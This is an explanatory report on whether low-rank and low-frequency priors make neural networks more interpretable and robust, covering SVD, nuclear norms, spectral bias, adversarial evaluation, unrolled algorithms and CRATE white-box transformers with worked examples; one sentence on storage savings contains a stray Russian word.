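# Low-rank and frequency priors in deep learning: do they make networks more interpretable and robust?

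## Rank, frequency and what it means to build structure into a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the network's error on a set of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well but give different outputs on new inputs, so the choice between them has to depend on something besides the data.

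In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word bias, now usually called inductive bias, for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), he also proved that a learner without any bias cannot outperform memorisation. A structural prior is an inductive bias in which the designer assumes a mathematical regularity in the data, the target function or the weights, and builds it into the learning method because theory or measurement suggests the task has it. Low rank and low frequency are two of the oldest such regularities, and both have long been familiar in signal processing. Roughly, a low-rank matrix acts along only a few directions, and a low-frequency signal changes slowly.

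### Where the structure can go

A designer can place either regularity at several points in a network.

| Place | Low rank | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The examples lie near a few directions in input space | A filter removes fine detail from each image |
| Weights | Two thin matrices replace one large matrix | The filters inside a layer are smooth |
| Weight updates | Later training adds a thin product to frozen weights | Later training changes only a few slow waves in the weights |
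| Activations (a layer's outputs) | The outputs occupy few directions | A smoothing step sits between layers |
| The learned function | The output depends on a few combinations of the inputs | The output changes slowly as the input changes |

Low-rank structure in a network's weights, weight updates, activations or gradients does not necessarily carry over to the others. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the example of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adapts a trained model by adding a low-rank update to its weights. The resulting weights generally do not have low rank. In a deep linear network, a chain of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, low-rank weights do force low-rank activations and gradients. Ordinary networks apply a nonlinear function after each matrix, which can raise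 the rank again.

Balzano and colleagues also distinguish low rank that a designer enforces from low rank that emerges in training without an explicit penalty. The second kind is an example of implicit bias.

### Singular values and rank

The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a rotation, followed by a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are called singular values and are listed by convention in decreasing order. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

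The matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9), which is nine times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 9 and 1, its rank is 2, and its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 9.

Strict rank is of little use for describing trained networks, because their weight matrices rarely have a singular value of exactly zero. A more useful measure is approximate rank, the smallest number of leading singular values whose squares make up a chosen share of the sum of all the squares. In the example, the squares are 81 and 1, so the first singular value accounts for 81/82, or 98.8%, of the sum. The approximate rank is therefore 1 at a 90% threshold and 2 at a 99% threshold, so calling a matrix "approximately low-rank" has a definite meaning only when the threshold is given.

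Keeping a matrix's r largest singular values, with their directions, and setting the others to zero gives a matrix of rank r. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank r or less is closer to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. Balzano and colleagues trace the result to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936; Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged. In the example, the best rank-one matrix has 4.5 in all four places. Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1, the square of the discarded singular value.

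The theorem is about how close two matrices are, but close matrices can still perform differently on a task. The rank-one matrix sends (1, −1) to zero, so if the correct label depends on the difference between the two inputs, the truncation discards all of the useful information even though it removes only 1.2% of the squared total.

Low rank also saves storage. A matrix with n rows and m columns has nm entries. Писать it as a product W₂W₁, where W₂ is n by r and W₁ is r by m, requires storing only r(n+m) entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 reduces the number of entries from about 16.8 million to 65,536, a factor of 256. The saving disappears once r reaches nm/(n+m), which for a square matrix is half its width.

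### The nuclear norm

Rank is hard to minimise directly. It takes only whole-number values, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. It is also not convex. A function is convex if its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points, and a convex problem has no false minima in which a search can get stuck. The 2 by 2 matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and zeros elsewhere, each have rank 1, but their average has rank 2.

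The usual substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Both diagonal matrices have nuclear norm 1, and so does their average. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) builds on the result that, among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. In that sense it is the best convex substitute. A larger matrix is first divided by its largest singular value. The example has nuclear norm 10 and largest singular value 9, so its rescaled nuclear norm is 10/9, which is below its rank of 2. According to *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (2021), the convex problem often has the same solution as the original rank problem, though this isn't guaranteed in general.

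Penalizing the nuclear norm instead of the rank also shrinks the singular values worth keeping. Suppose we look for the matrix that minimizes half the sum of squared differences from the example plus the nuclear norm. The solution subtracts 1 from each singular value, stopping at zero, so 9 and 1 become 8 and 0, and every entry of the resulting matrix is 4. The rank falls to one, as it did under truncation, but truncation left the larger singular value at 9.

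### The Fourier transform and low-pass filters

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of N numbers as a sum of waves, where wave 0 is a constant. The coefficient for wave k is Xₖ = Σ xₜ e^(−2πikt/N), where t runs over the positions in the list. The size of Xₖ measures how much of wave k the list contains.

Four successive measurements of 8, 3, 2 and 3 have the Fourier coefficients 16, 6, 4 and 6. The 16 is four times the average, which is 4. The two 6s together describe a slow wave that completes one cycle over the four positions (3, 0, −3, 0). The 4 describes the fastest wave that four samples can represent (1, −1, 1, −1). A low-pass filter sets the coefficients for frequencies above a cutoff to zero and transforms back. Removing the fastest wave leaves 7, 4, 1, 4, a smoother signal. Blurring a photograph applies a low-pass filter in two dimensions.

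The singular value decomposition takes its directions from the matrix being decomposed, whereas the Fourier waves are the same for every signal. A designer who uses a low-rank prior therefore assumes only that few directions matter, while one who uses a low-frequency prior also decides in advance which ones.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

The four-number example concerns only input frequency, which is how fast a signal varies across its time steps or an image varies across its pixels. Function frequency is how fast a network's output varies as its input changes. Either can be high while the other is low.

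Two hypothetical detectors read the four measurements. The first computes a tenth of the alternating sum x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃. It responds only to the highest input frequency, but its function frequency is low because its output changes slowly and linearly. The second returns the sine of 1,000 times the average of the measurements. It uses only the lowest input frequency, but its function frequency is very high because adding just 0.00314 to every measurement reverses the sign of its output. The low-pass filter removes everything the first detector responds to and leaves the second detector's output unchanged.

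Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, make the same distinction between the frequencies in an input and those of the function a network computes, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An image of constant brightness contains only the zero input frequency, and a sharp edge adds high ones. A classifier that separates 0s from 1s is a function of 784 pixel values, and if that function has strong high frequencies, a small change to one pixel may change the answer.

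The frequencies of the function a network learns are often confused with the frequencies in its input images. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) described spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit low function frequencies before high ones. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this does not mean networks learn the coarse parts of images first. The input frequencies a network learns early depend on the dataset. He and colleagues add that low frequencies dominate in most real image collections, which helps to explain why the confusion persists.

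Function frequency is also much harder to measure. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and nobody can sample such a function densely enough for a full Fourier transform. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) instead blend one image into another, typically in 50 to 100 equal steps, record the network's output at each step, and apply a one-dimensional Fourier transform to those outputs. They then measure the share of the result above a cutoff frequency. This measure covers only the paths they sample, so it is a proxy for the frequency content of the whole function.

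### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint makes it impossible for a network to violate the structure. For example, a layer stored as W₂W₁ with inner size r can never exceed rank r, whatever the training data. A soft constraint, such as a nuclear norm penalty, penalizes departures from the structure, but enough contrary evidence in the data can outweigh the penalty.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the contrast between hard and soft constraints with the convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image. Such a network is equivalent to one that connects every pixel to every unit, with the long-range connections removed and the remaining ones forced to share their values. The soft version keeps all the connections but penalises the size of those that a convolutional network would lack and the differences between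 those that it would share. Wilson also gives the example of a high-degree polynomial with a penalty γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. Data on a straight line produce a straight line, and higher powers enter only when they are needed to fit the data.

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turn this into a general method. The model is the sum of a part that obeys the structure exactly and a free part, with a preference for keeping the free part small. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tests a version in which the training loss is the prediction error plus β times the average squared output of the free part. The model is unconstrained at β = 0, and as β grows without limit the free part vanishes and the constraint becomes hard. A low-rank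 layer could take the same form, W₂W₁ + R, with the penalty on R.

Even a hard constraint holds only to the extent that the implementation enforces it. For example, when an image shifts, a convolutional network's output should shift with it, but Wilson notes that in practice aliasing (an error from sampling an image too coarsely) breaks this symmetry.

### Two kinds of robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to common corruptions as the probability that a classifier still gives the right label, averaged over a set of corruptions that do not depend on the classifier. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, contrast change and compression, at five levels of severity. Running the classifier on the corrupted images and counting its correct labels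 gives an estimate of this average.

Adversarial robustness is measured in the worst case. The attacker studies the network and picks the most harmful change δ to the input within a size limit ε, such as changing no pixel by more than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs x for which the classifier is right on x + δ for every permitted δ. Testing a sample of changes cannot show that the classifier is right on all of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

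Researchers therefore search for failures, usually by following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues describe how a defence can hinder this search through gradient masking, which distorts the gradients so that standard attacks fail but leaves as many harmful inputs as before. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of it, and restricted only by the stated limits. Against a low-pass filter, for example, an adaptive attacker would put the whole change into the frequencies that pass through.

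Even adaptive attacks can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. A successful attack puts an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a failed attack may just mean that nobody has found a better one, so only a proof can establish a lower bound. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that most defences in use lack such proofs and were adopted because they appear to work, which leaves them open to new attacks.

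### "Interpretable" and "verifiable"

In this report, a network is interpretable to the extent that a person can predict or edit its behaviour from its parts. Someone who claims to understand a component should be able to predict what will happen when it is removed, and removing it should confirm the prediction.

This is a stricter standard than some advocates of priors apply. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) lists interpretability as a useful feature of many inductive biases, because the assumption was made by a person. Readers can understand that assumption, but the weights trained under it may still be as opaque as any others.

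A low-rank layer W₂W₁ can be factored in infinitely many ways, because it equals (W₂Q)(Q⁻¹W₁) for any invertible r by r matrix Q. A single column of W₂ therefore has no fixed meaning. The singular value decomposition removes most of this freedom by requiring perpendicular directions, but perpendicularity need not correspond to anything in the task. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, point out that under mild conditions, arrays with three or more indices have a unique decomposition into rank-one pieces, apart from the order and scale of the pieces. They argue that this permits a direct interpretation of the factors. Uniqueness gives a person something definite to interpret, but only an experiment can show whether the pieces mean anything to that person.

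A network is verifiable with respect to a property if someone can prove that the property holds. For example, the property might be that the label stays the same for every input within a given distance of a particular image, and a proof of this is called a certificate. For the matrix with singular values 9 and 1, it is easy to prove a bound on how much the output can change. The matrix magnifies a change in its input by a factor of at most 9 (its Lipschitz constant), so a change of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.9. The rank-one truncation keeps the singular value 9, so the bound does not improve.

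Proofs are much harder for whole networks. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact verification was often computationally intractable even for modest-sized networks, and that a certificate for one set of images proves nothing about other images. It is also possible to prove something about a network without understanding how it works. An engineer can compute the largest singular value of a matrix with a million entries, and so bound its effect on every possible input, without being able to explain any of the entries.

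## The case for building known structure in

Three groups of researchers make this case most fully. Signal-processing researchers turn algorithms they already understand into networks. A school around Yi Ma, of Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, starts from the observation that real data lie close to low-dimensional sets. Michael Bronstein and colleagues set out geometric deep learning, a programme for deriving network architectures from a problem's symmetries.

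All of them object to designing networks by trial and error. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from Ma's school, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) instead propose a "deductive" method, in which the designer states what structure the data have and then derives the layers from it. In *Learning Deep Low-dimensional Models from High-Dimensional Data*, Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that classical algorithms and deep networks both succeed only by correctly identifying low-dimensional structure in real data. They make three arguments for building known structure in.

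- Examples: a learner needs more examples the larger its hypothesis space, which is the set of functions it can end up with. Structure that the target really has makes this space smaller without excluding the target. A learner with the structure therefore needs fewer examples.
- Meaning: every quantity in a known algorithm has a role that its designer can state. A network that copies the algorithm step by step contains the same quantities, and training changes their values but not their roles. People can therefore read the trained network.
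- Theorems: mathematicians have proved results about everything that has a certain structure. A learner with that structure falls under those results, so its designer gets the guarantees for free.

### Fewer examples

A standard bound supports the argument about examples. Suppose the hypothesis space H is finite and the learner sees m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H has an error rate on new inputs within √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2m) of its error rate on the examples. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy therefore grows with ln|H|. If a network stores each weight in 16 bits, ln|H| is proportional to the number of weights, so halving the number of weights roughly halves the number of examples needed.

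Low rank can remove far more than half of a matrix's free numbers. A general 100 by 100 matrix has 10,000, but one of rank 2 has only 396. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved that, with high probability, nuclear norm minimisation recovers an n by n matrix of rank r from on the order of rn log n suitable random measurements. A general matrix requires n². Other researchers have used the same premise in reinforcement learning, where they treat tables of action values as low-rank, and in ME-Net, a defence that rebuilds attacked images as low-rank matrices.

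The argument assumes that the target lies in the smaller space. Suppose the target is the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), whose singular values are 9 and 1, and the designer has fixed the rank at 1. If the inputs have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error cannot fall below 1, the square of the missing singular value, however many examples the model is trained on.

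The argument is also incomplete because the bound shows how many examples are enough, but not how many an unstructured network needs. If gradient descent is already biased toward low-rank or slowly varying functions, training explores a much smaller space than the unstructured network's weight count suggests, and the designer's constraint may do little to reduce the number of examples needed.

### Symmetry, the clearest case

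A symmetry is a transformation of the input with a known effect on the correct output. A function f is equivariant to a group of transformations if f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in the group. For example, shifting a photograph of a cat should shift the cat's outline by the same amount. The label "cat" should not change, a special case called invariance.

A linear layer that takes four measurements and returns four numbers generally has 16 free weights. If the layer must be equivariant to cyclic shifts, which move every value one place along and the last value to the front, it has only four, because each row of the weight matrix must repeat the row above it, shifted by one place. The layer is then a convolution, which rescales each Fourier wave separately without mixing frequencies. A low-pass filter is one example. Imposing shift symmetry therefore already makes the Fourier waves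 the layer's natural directions, and a low-frequency prior adds only the claim that the slow waves matter most.

The benefit of building in a known symmetry has a short proof. Any predictor f can be made equivariant by applying it to every transformed copy of the input, undoing the transformation on each output and averaging the results. If the target is also equivariant, transformed inputs are as common as the originals, and the transformations preserve lengths, then each term in the average has the same mean squared error as f. The error of an average cannot exceed the average of the errors, so the averaged predictor does at least as well as f. The improvement equals the mean squared size of the part of f that breaks the symmetry, so a network that has already learned the symmetry from data gains nothing from this averaging.

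Symmetry is the clearest case because people can sometimes know it before seeing any data. Under the laws of physics, the energy of an isolated molecule is exactly the same whichever way the molecule faces. Rotational symmetry is a weaker assumption for photographs, because people usually photograph objects the right way up. Half a turn also makes a 6 into a 9, so a digit classifier that is invariant to all rotations cannot tell the two apart. No comparable law fixes the rank of an image-classification task.

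### From an algorithm to a network

Algorithm unrolling supplies the main evidence for the argument about meaning. It began with sparse recovery. A scientist has measurements y and believes that y ≈ Dx, where the columns of the matrix D are known patterns called atoms, and x has few nonzero entries. There are more atoms than measurements, so infinitely many x fit. The usual remedy is to minimise

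½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), also called iterative soft thresholding, repeats one step:

xₖ₊₁ = S(xₖ + ηDᵀ(y − Dxₖ)).

The part inside the brackets is a gradient step of size η that improves the fit. The function S then moves every entry towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. A nuclear norm penalty does the same to singular values.

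Take three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the measurements (3, 4), which are exactly five times the third atom. Starting from zero with λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the first step gives (1, 1.5, 2), which wrongly uses all three atoms. The first two entries take 21 steps to reach zero, and the third then settles at 4 instead of 5 because of the penalty.

In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun rewrote the step as a network layer:

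xₖ₊₁ = S(Wₜxₖ + Wₑy), with Wₑ = ηDᵀ, Wₜ = I − ηDᵀD and threshold θ = ηλ.

They stacked a fixed number of these layers and trained Wₑ, Wₜ and θ by gradient descent on measurements paired with their sparse codes. Their network, LISTA (learned ISTA), reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of the original algorithm.

Before training, each part has a clear role. Wₑ scores how well the measurements match each atom, and Wₜ corrects those scores for overlap between atoms. In the example, the Wₜ entry linking the first and third atoms is −0.3, so using one lowers the score of the other. Scores below the threshold θ count as noise.

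### Do the matrices keep their meaning?

LISTA doesn't force Wₜ to stay tied to Wₑ and D, so training can break these relations. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and Its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) shows that, under mild conditions, if each layer has its own weights and the network recovers the correct codes, the difference between Wₜ and I − WₑD must approach zero as the layers get deeper. With this relation built in, suitable weights reduce the error by at least a constant factor per layer.

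One relation therefore still holds in a successful network, but Wₑ need not stay equal to ηDᵀ. The result also concerns the limit of great depth, whereas unrolled networks often have only a dozen or so layers, and proving that suitable weights exist does not prove that gradient descent finds them. Researchers later narrowed the gap by deriving good weights directly from D with a formula, and a network with these weights performed as well as a fully trained one.

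The same method works for low-rank structure. CORONA, a network for ultrasound films of blood flow, splits each film into a low-rank part for the slow-moving tissue and a sparse part for the blood vessels. It has about 1,800 parameters, while the generic network it was compared with has 8,300. CORONA replaces the original algorithm's matrix multiplications with convolutions. Changes that loosen the algorithm like this are common, and they usually improve accuracy but can remove the guarantee of convergence.

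In these applications, the matrices' labels refer to something outside the network. The physics of a scanner determines D, so an engineer can compare the learned weights with it. The argument that the labels are meaningful is weaker when nobody knows D in advance and the network has to learn it.

### CRATE, a transformer derived from an objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) took this further step with CRATE (coding rate reduction transformer). An ordinary transformer splits its input into tokens, such as image patches or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which mixes information between tokens according to their similarity, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

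Yu and colleagues proposed that good token vectors maximise an objective they call sparse rate reduction:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀.

Z holds N tokens of d numbers each, and ‖Z‖₀ counts its nonzero entries. The coding rate R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²)ZZᵀ) estimates how many bits it takes to store the tokens to precision ε, and it depends only on the singular values of Z. If d/Nε² is 1 and the singular values are 3 and 1, the rate is ½(log₂10 + log₂2), or 2.16 bits. Putting the same sum of squares into a single direction lowers the rate to 1.73 bits, so the coding rate behaves like a smooth version of rank. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates after projecting the tokens onto each of K small sets of directions, U₁ to U_K. The objective thus rewards tokens that spread out overall but use few directions within each set.

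Each CRATE layer approximates two optimisation steps. For the step that lowers Rᶜ, write Aₖ = UₖᵀZ and γ = p/Nε², where p is the number of directions in each set. The exact gradient is

γ Σₖ UₖAₖ(I + γAₖᵀAₖ)⁻¹.

Yu and colleagues approximate the inverse and apply a softmax to the similarities AₖᵀAₖ, turning them into positive weights that sum to one. The result, Σₖ UₖAₖ softmax(AₖᵀAₖ), has the form of attention, except that a single matrix Uₖ replaces the usual query, key and value matrices.

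The other step replaces the MLP with one ISTA step that uses a learned square dictionary D. Yu and colleagues forbid negative entries in the output, which turns the soft threshold into the ReLU function, max(0, x), that many MLPs already use. They also assume that D is nearly orthogonal, so the step hardly changes R(Z) and they can leave that term out.

Gradient descent trains U and D to reduce the classification error, not to improve the objective. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), a longer paper on the same design, presents this separation of forward "optimization" from backward "learning" as a strength and calls the architecture "fully mathematically interpretable". The learned directions in U may still have no meaning that a person can recognize.

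### Accuracy against ordinary transformers

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. ViT is the ordinary vision transformer, and ToST is a later white-box design from Ma's school.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% | Yu and colleagues |
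| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| ToST-Small | 22.6 | 77.9% | Buchanan and colleagues |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 79.8% | Buchanan and colleagues |

At about 22 million parameters, the white-box models trail ViT by 1.6 and 1.9 points. Yu and colleagues call CRATE's results similar to ViT's, which is fair at that size, but they also report a ViT that beats CRATE-Large with less than a tenth of the parameters. The two scores for ViT-Small differ by more than seven points, so comparisons between papers mean little here.

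In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to close the gap by changing the sparse-coding step of a CRATE model that scored 68.5%. Making the dictionary four times as wide raised the score by 5.3 points. Using a separate matrix to rebuild each token from its code raised it by another 2.0, and adding the result to the old token instead of replacing it gave a further 0.7. With smaller image patches, a larger model and more training data than the original CRATE had, they reached 85.1%.

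Yang and colleagues maintain that these changes preserve the model's mathematical interpretability. The change that produced the largest gain keeps the sparse-coding problem intact, but it uses a dictionary with more columns than rows. The columns of such a dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, as CRATE's derivation assumed they were. The other two changes make the block look much more like an ordinary MLP. On language, their 120-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for the similarly sized GPT-2, though they had run only 55% of the planned training.

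### What the interpretability tests measured

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries after each layer of trained CRATE models, averaged over 1,000 images. Both mostly fell from layer to layer. This is a worthwhile check of whether the layers do what the derivation predicts, but it does not test whether a person can predict the network's behaviour.

A test on images by Yang and colleagues comes closer to human concepts. They used features from several networks to cut objects out of photographs, without training the networks on outlines. CRATE-Base scored 1.0 out of 100, ViT-Base 0.4 and their own large model 1.4. CRATE's features follow objects better than ViT's, but all three models segment objects very poorly.

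Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested how well individual neurons in language models could be explained. One language model read passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. Another predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The headline gain of 103% comes from six-layer models on one metric, where CRATE scored 6.36 and GPT-2 scored 3.14. With 12 layers, CRATE scored 6.8 to GPT-2's 6.34 on a second metric and 8.88 to 8.65 on a third. With one layer, GPT-2 scored higher on all three. Even the better scores are low, since a perfect correlation would score 100.

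Bai and Ma also compared CRATE with sparse autoencoders, which need no special architecture. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a trained model's activations as combinations of a few features. In models of one to three layers, GPT-2 with sparse autoencoders scored higher than CRATE on the metric that uses short passages and lower on those that use long ones. Adding a sparse autoencoder to CRATE raised its short-passage score by 34.8 points and lowered a long-passage score by 10.2, so the built-in sparsity alone gave less than half of the possible improvement on short passages. CRATE was also worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, although at the largest size it had about a third fewer parameters.

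### Do the layers optimise the objective?

In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found that Yu and colleagues' final layer in effect has a sign error, though the algebra behind it does not. The derivation expands the gradient of Rᶜ into a first-order term, which shrinks the tokens, and a second-order term, which enlarges them. It keeps the shrinkage as a factor on the old tokens, but the final layer omits that factor.

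One token with a single coordinate s = 1 shows the effect. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, an exact gradient step reduces s to 0.95. The step without the shrinkage raises s to 1.1, which increases the coding rate that the step should lower. Hu and colleagues ran 12 attention-only layers on random tokens with random orthonormal directions, and the coding rate rose at every layer.

They then trained four complete versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The version as derived reached 76.87% accuracy. Reversing the sign of the attention term, so that the step lowers the coding rate as the objective requires, raised accuracy to 81.52%. The CRATE that Yu and colleagues used showed a larger gain, reaching 86.67%, but it replaces the output matrix with free weights that have no role in the derivation.

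With both parts of each layer in place, untrained networks improved the full objective over roughly the first nine layers. Training then worsened it at nearly every layer. Yu and colleagues had reported that training had the opposite effect, but they measured compression and sparsity separately and used ImageNet, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that too much compression discards information the classifier needs.

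The objective may still be useful as a measurement. Across the models Hu and colleagues trained, it predicted the gap between training and validation loss better than any of the 22 alternatives they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.445 among networks of one width. Adding the objective to the training loss as a soft penalty raised CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.12 points.

### When the theorems carry over

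A theorem applies to a trained network only if the network meets its conditions. A convolution with cyclic shifts is equivariant whatever its weights, so training cannot break its equivariance. Most results about low-rank and sparse structure, however, also require conditions on the weights or the data. Balzano, Bruna Estrach and colleagues, in a guest editorial published in May 2026 for a journal issue on deep learning theory, describe parts of the field's mathematical foundations as "incomplete, contested, or only beginning to crystallize".

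*Token Statistics Transformer* (2024), which introduced ToST, illustrates the difficulty. ToST's attention takes time proportional to the number of tokens, rather than to its square as in ordinary attention. The speedup comes from an upper bound on the coding rate that uses only the diagonal entries of a matrix of token statistics, in a chosen set of perpendicular directions. The bound is exact only if those directions make the matrix diagonal. For the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the true rate is again 2.16 bits, but the bound in the original coordinates is 2.58 bits.

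ToST uses the same learned directions for every input. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that an exact bound would require new directions for each input, which they call impractical. They suggest that the layer can rotate the tokens towards the fixed directions instead. In practice, they also do not force the directions to be perpendicular. Without that constraint, the formula is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because shrinking every direction towards zero would lower the formula's value without changing the true rate.

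*Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) tightens the bound by keeping some off-diagonal entries. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.42% to 86.81%, but training took longer. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Another recent design, from *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), removes the learned dictionary. It replaces CRATE's ISTA step with a ReLU and relies on a separate pretraining method to spread the tokens out. The model has about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE and scores 88.88% on CIFAR-10, against CRATE's 89.18%. The pretraining also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the dictionary's effect. Still, the model comes close to CRATE's accuracy without a part that has a precise role in the derivation. The same paper reports that ordinary vision transformers also keep competitive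 accuracy when ReLUs replace all their MLPs and the smaller network is trained to imitate the original.

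## The case for letting training find the structure

The benefit of building structure into a network depends on how much of that structure the network would have learned anyway. Sceptics expect the network to learn most of it, for two reasons. First, general methods with more data and computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Second, gradient descent tends to find simple functions even when the loss does not penalise complexity, so imposing low rank or low frequency may add little. These reasons are independent, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

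### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known version of the historical argument for letting training find the structure in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models replaced systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

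Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Adding human knowledge helps a researcher who has a fixed amount of computation, but far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a method, which makes the extra computation harder to use.

The essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. It also concedes that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. Most of its examples concern people's ideas about how they play games, hear or see. Those ideas are approximate, so enough data can improve on them, but no amount of data can improve on an exact law such as a molecule's rotational symmetry. The historical argument against building in such a law therefore has to rest on efficiency and convenience.

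### How a linear network comes to prefer low rank

The mathematical argument is easiest to follow in a network that is just a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, trained to match a target matrix Φ. The inner dimension is large enough to allow any rank. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reduces half the sum of squared differences by changing the weights as follows:

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Φ − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (Φ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

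The weights are balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Under these equations, both sides of the balance condition change at the same rate, so weights that start balanced stay balanced. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) states the same result for linear networks of any depth.

Suppose the starting weights are also aligned with the singular directions of Φ. Each singular value s of the product then evolves independently of the others. Because the weights are balanced, the two matrices contribute equal factors w, so s = w². If σ is the matching singular value of Φ, then dw/dt = w(σ − s), and the chain rule gives

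ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

While s is tiny it grows roughly like e^(2σt), so a direction with a large σ takes off much sooner. The full solution, starting from s₀, is

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt)),

which reaches half of σ at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). Starting from 0.001, a direction with σ = 10 gets there at about t = 0.46 and one with σ = 1 at about t = 3.45. The table adds a direction that the target does not contain at all.

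| Time | σ = 10 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.46 | 5.0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 3.45 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

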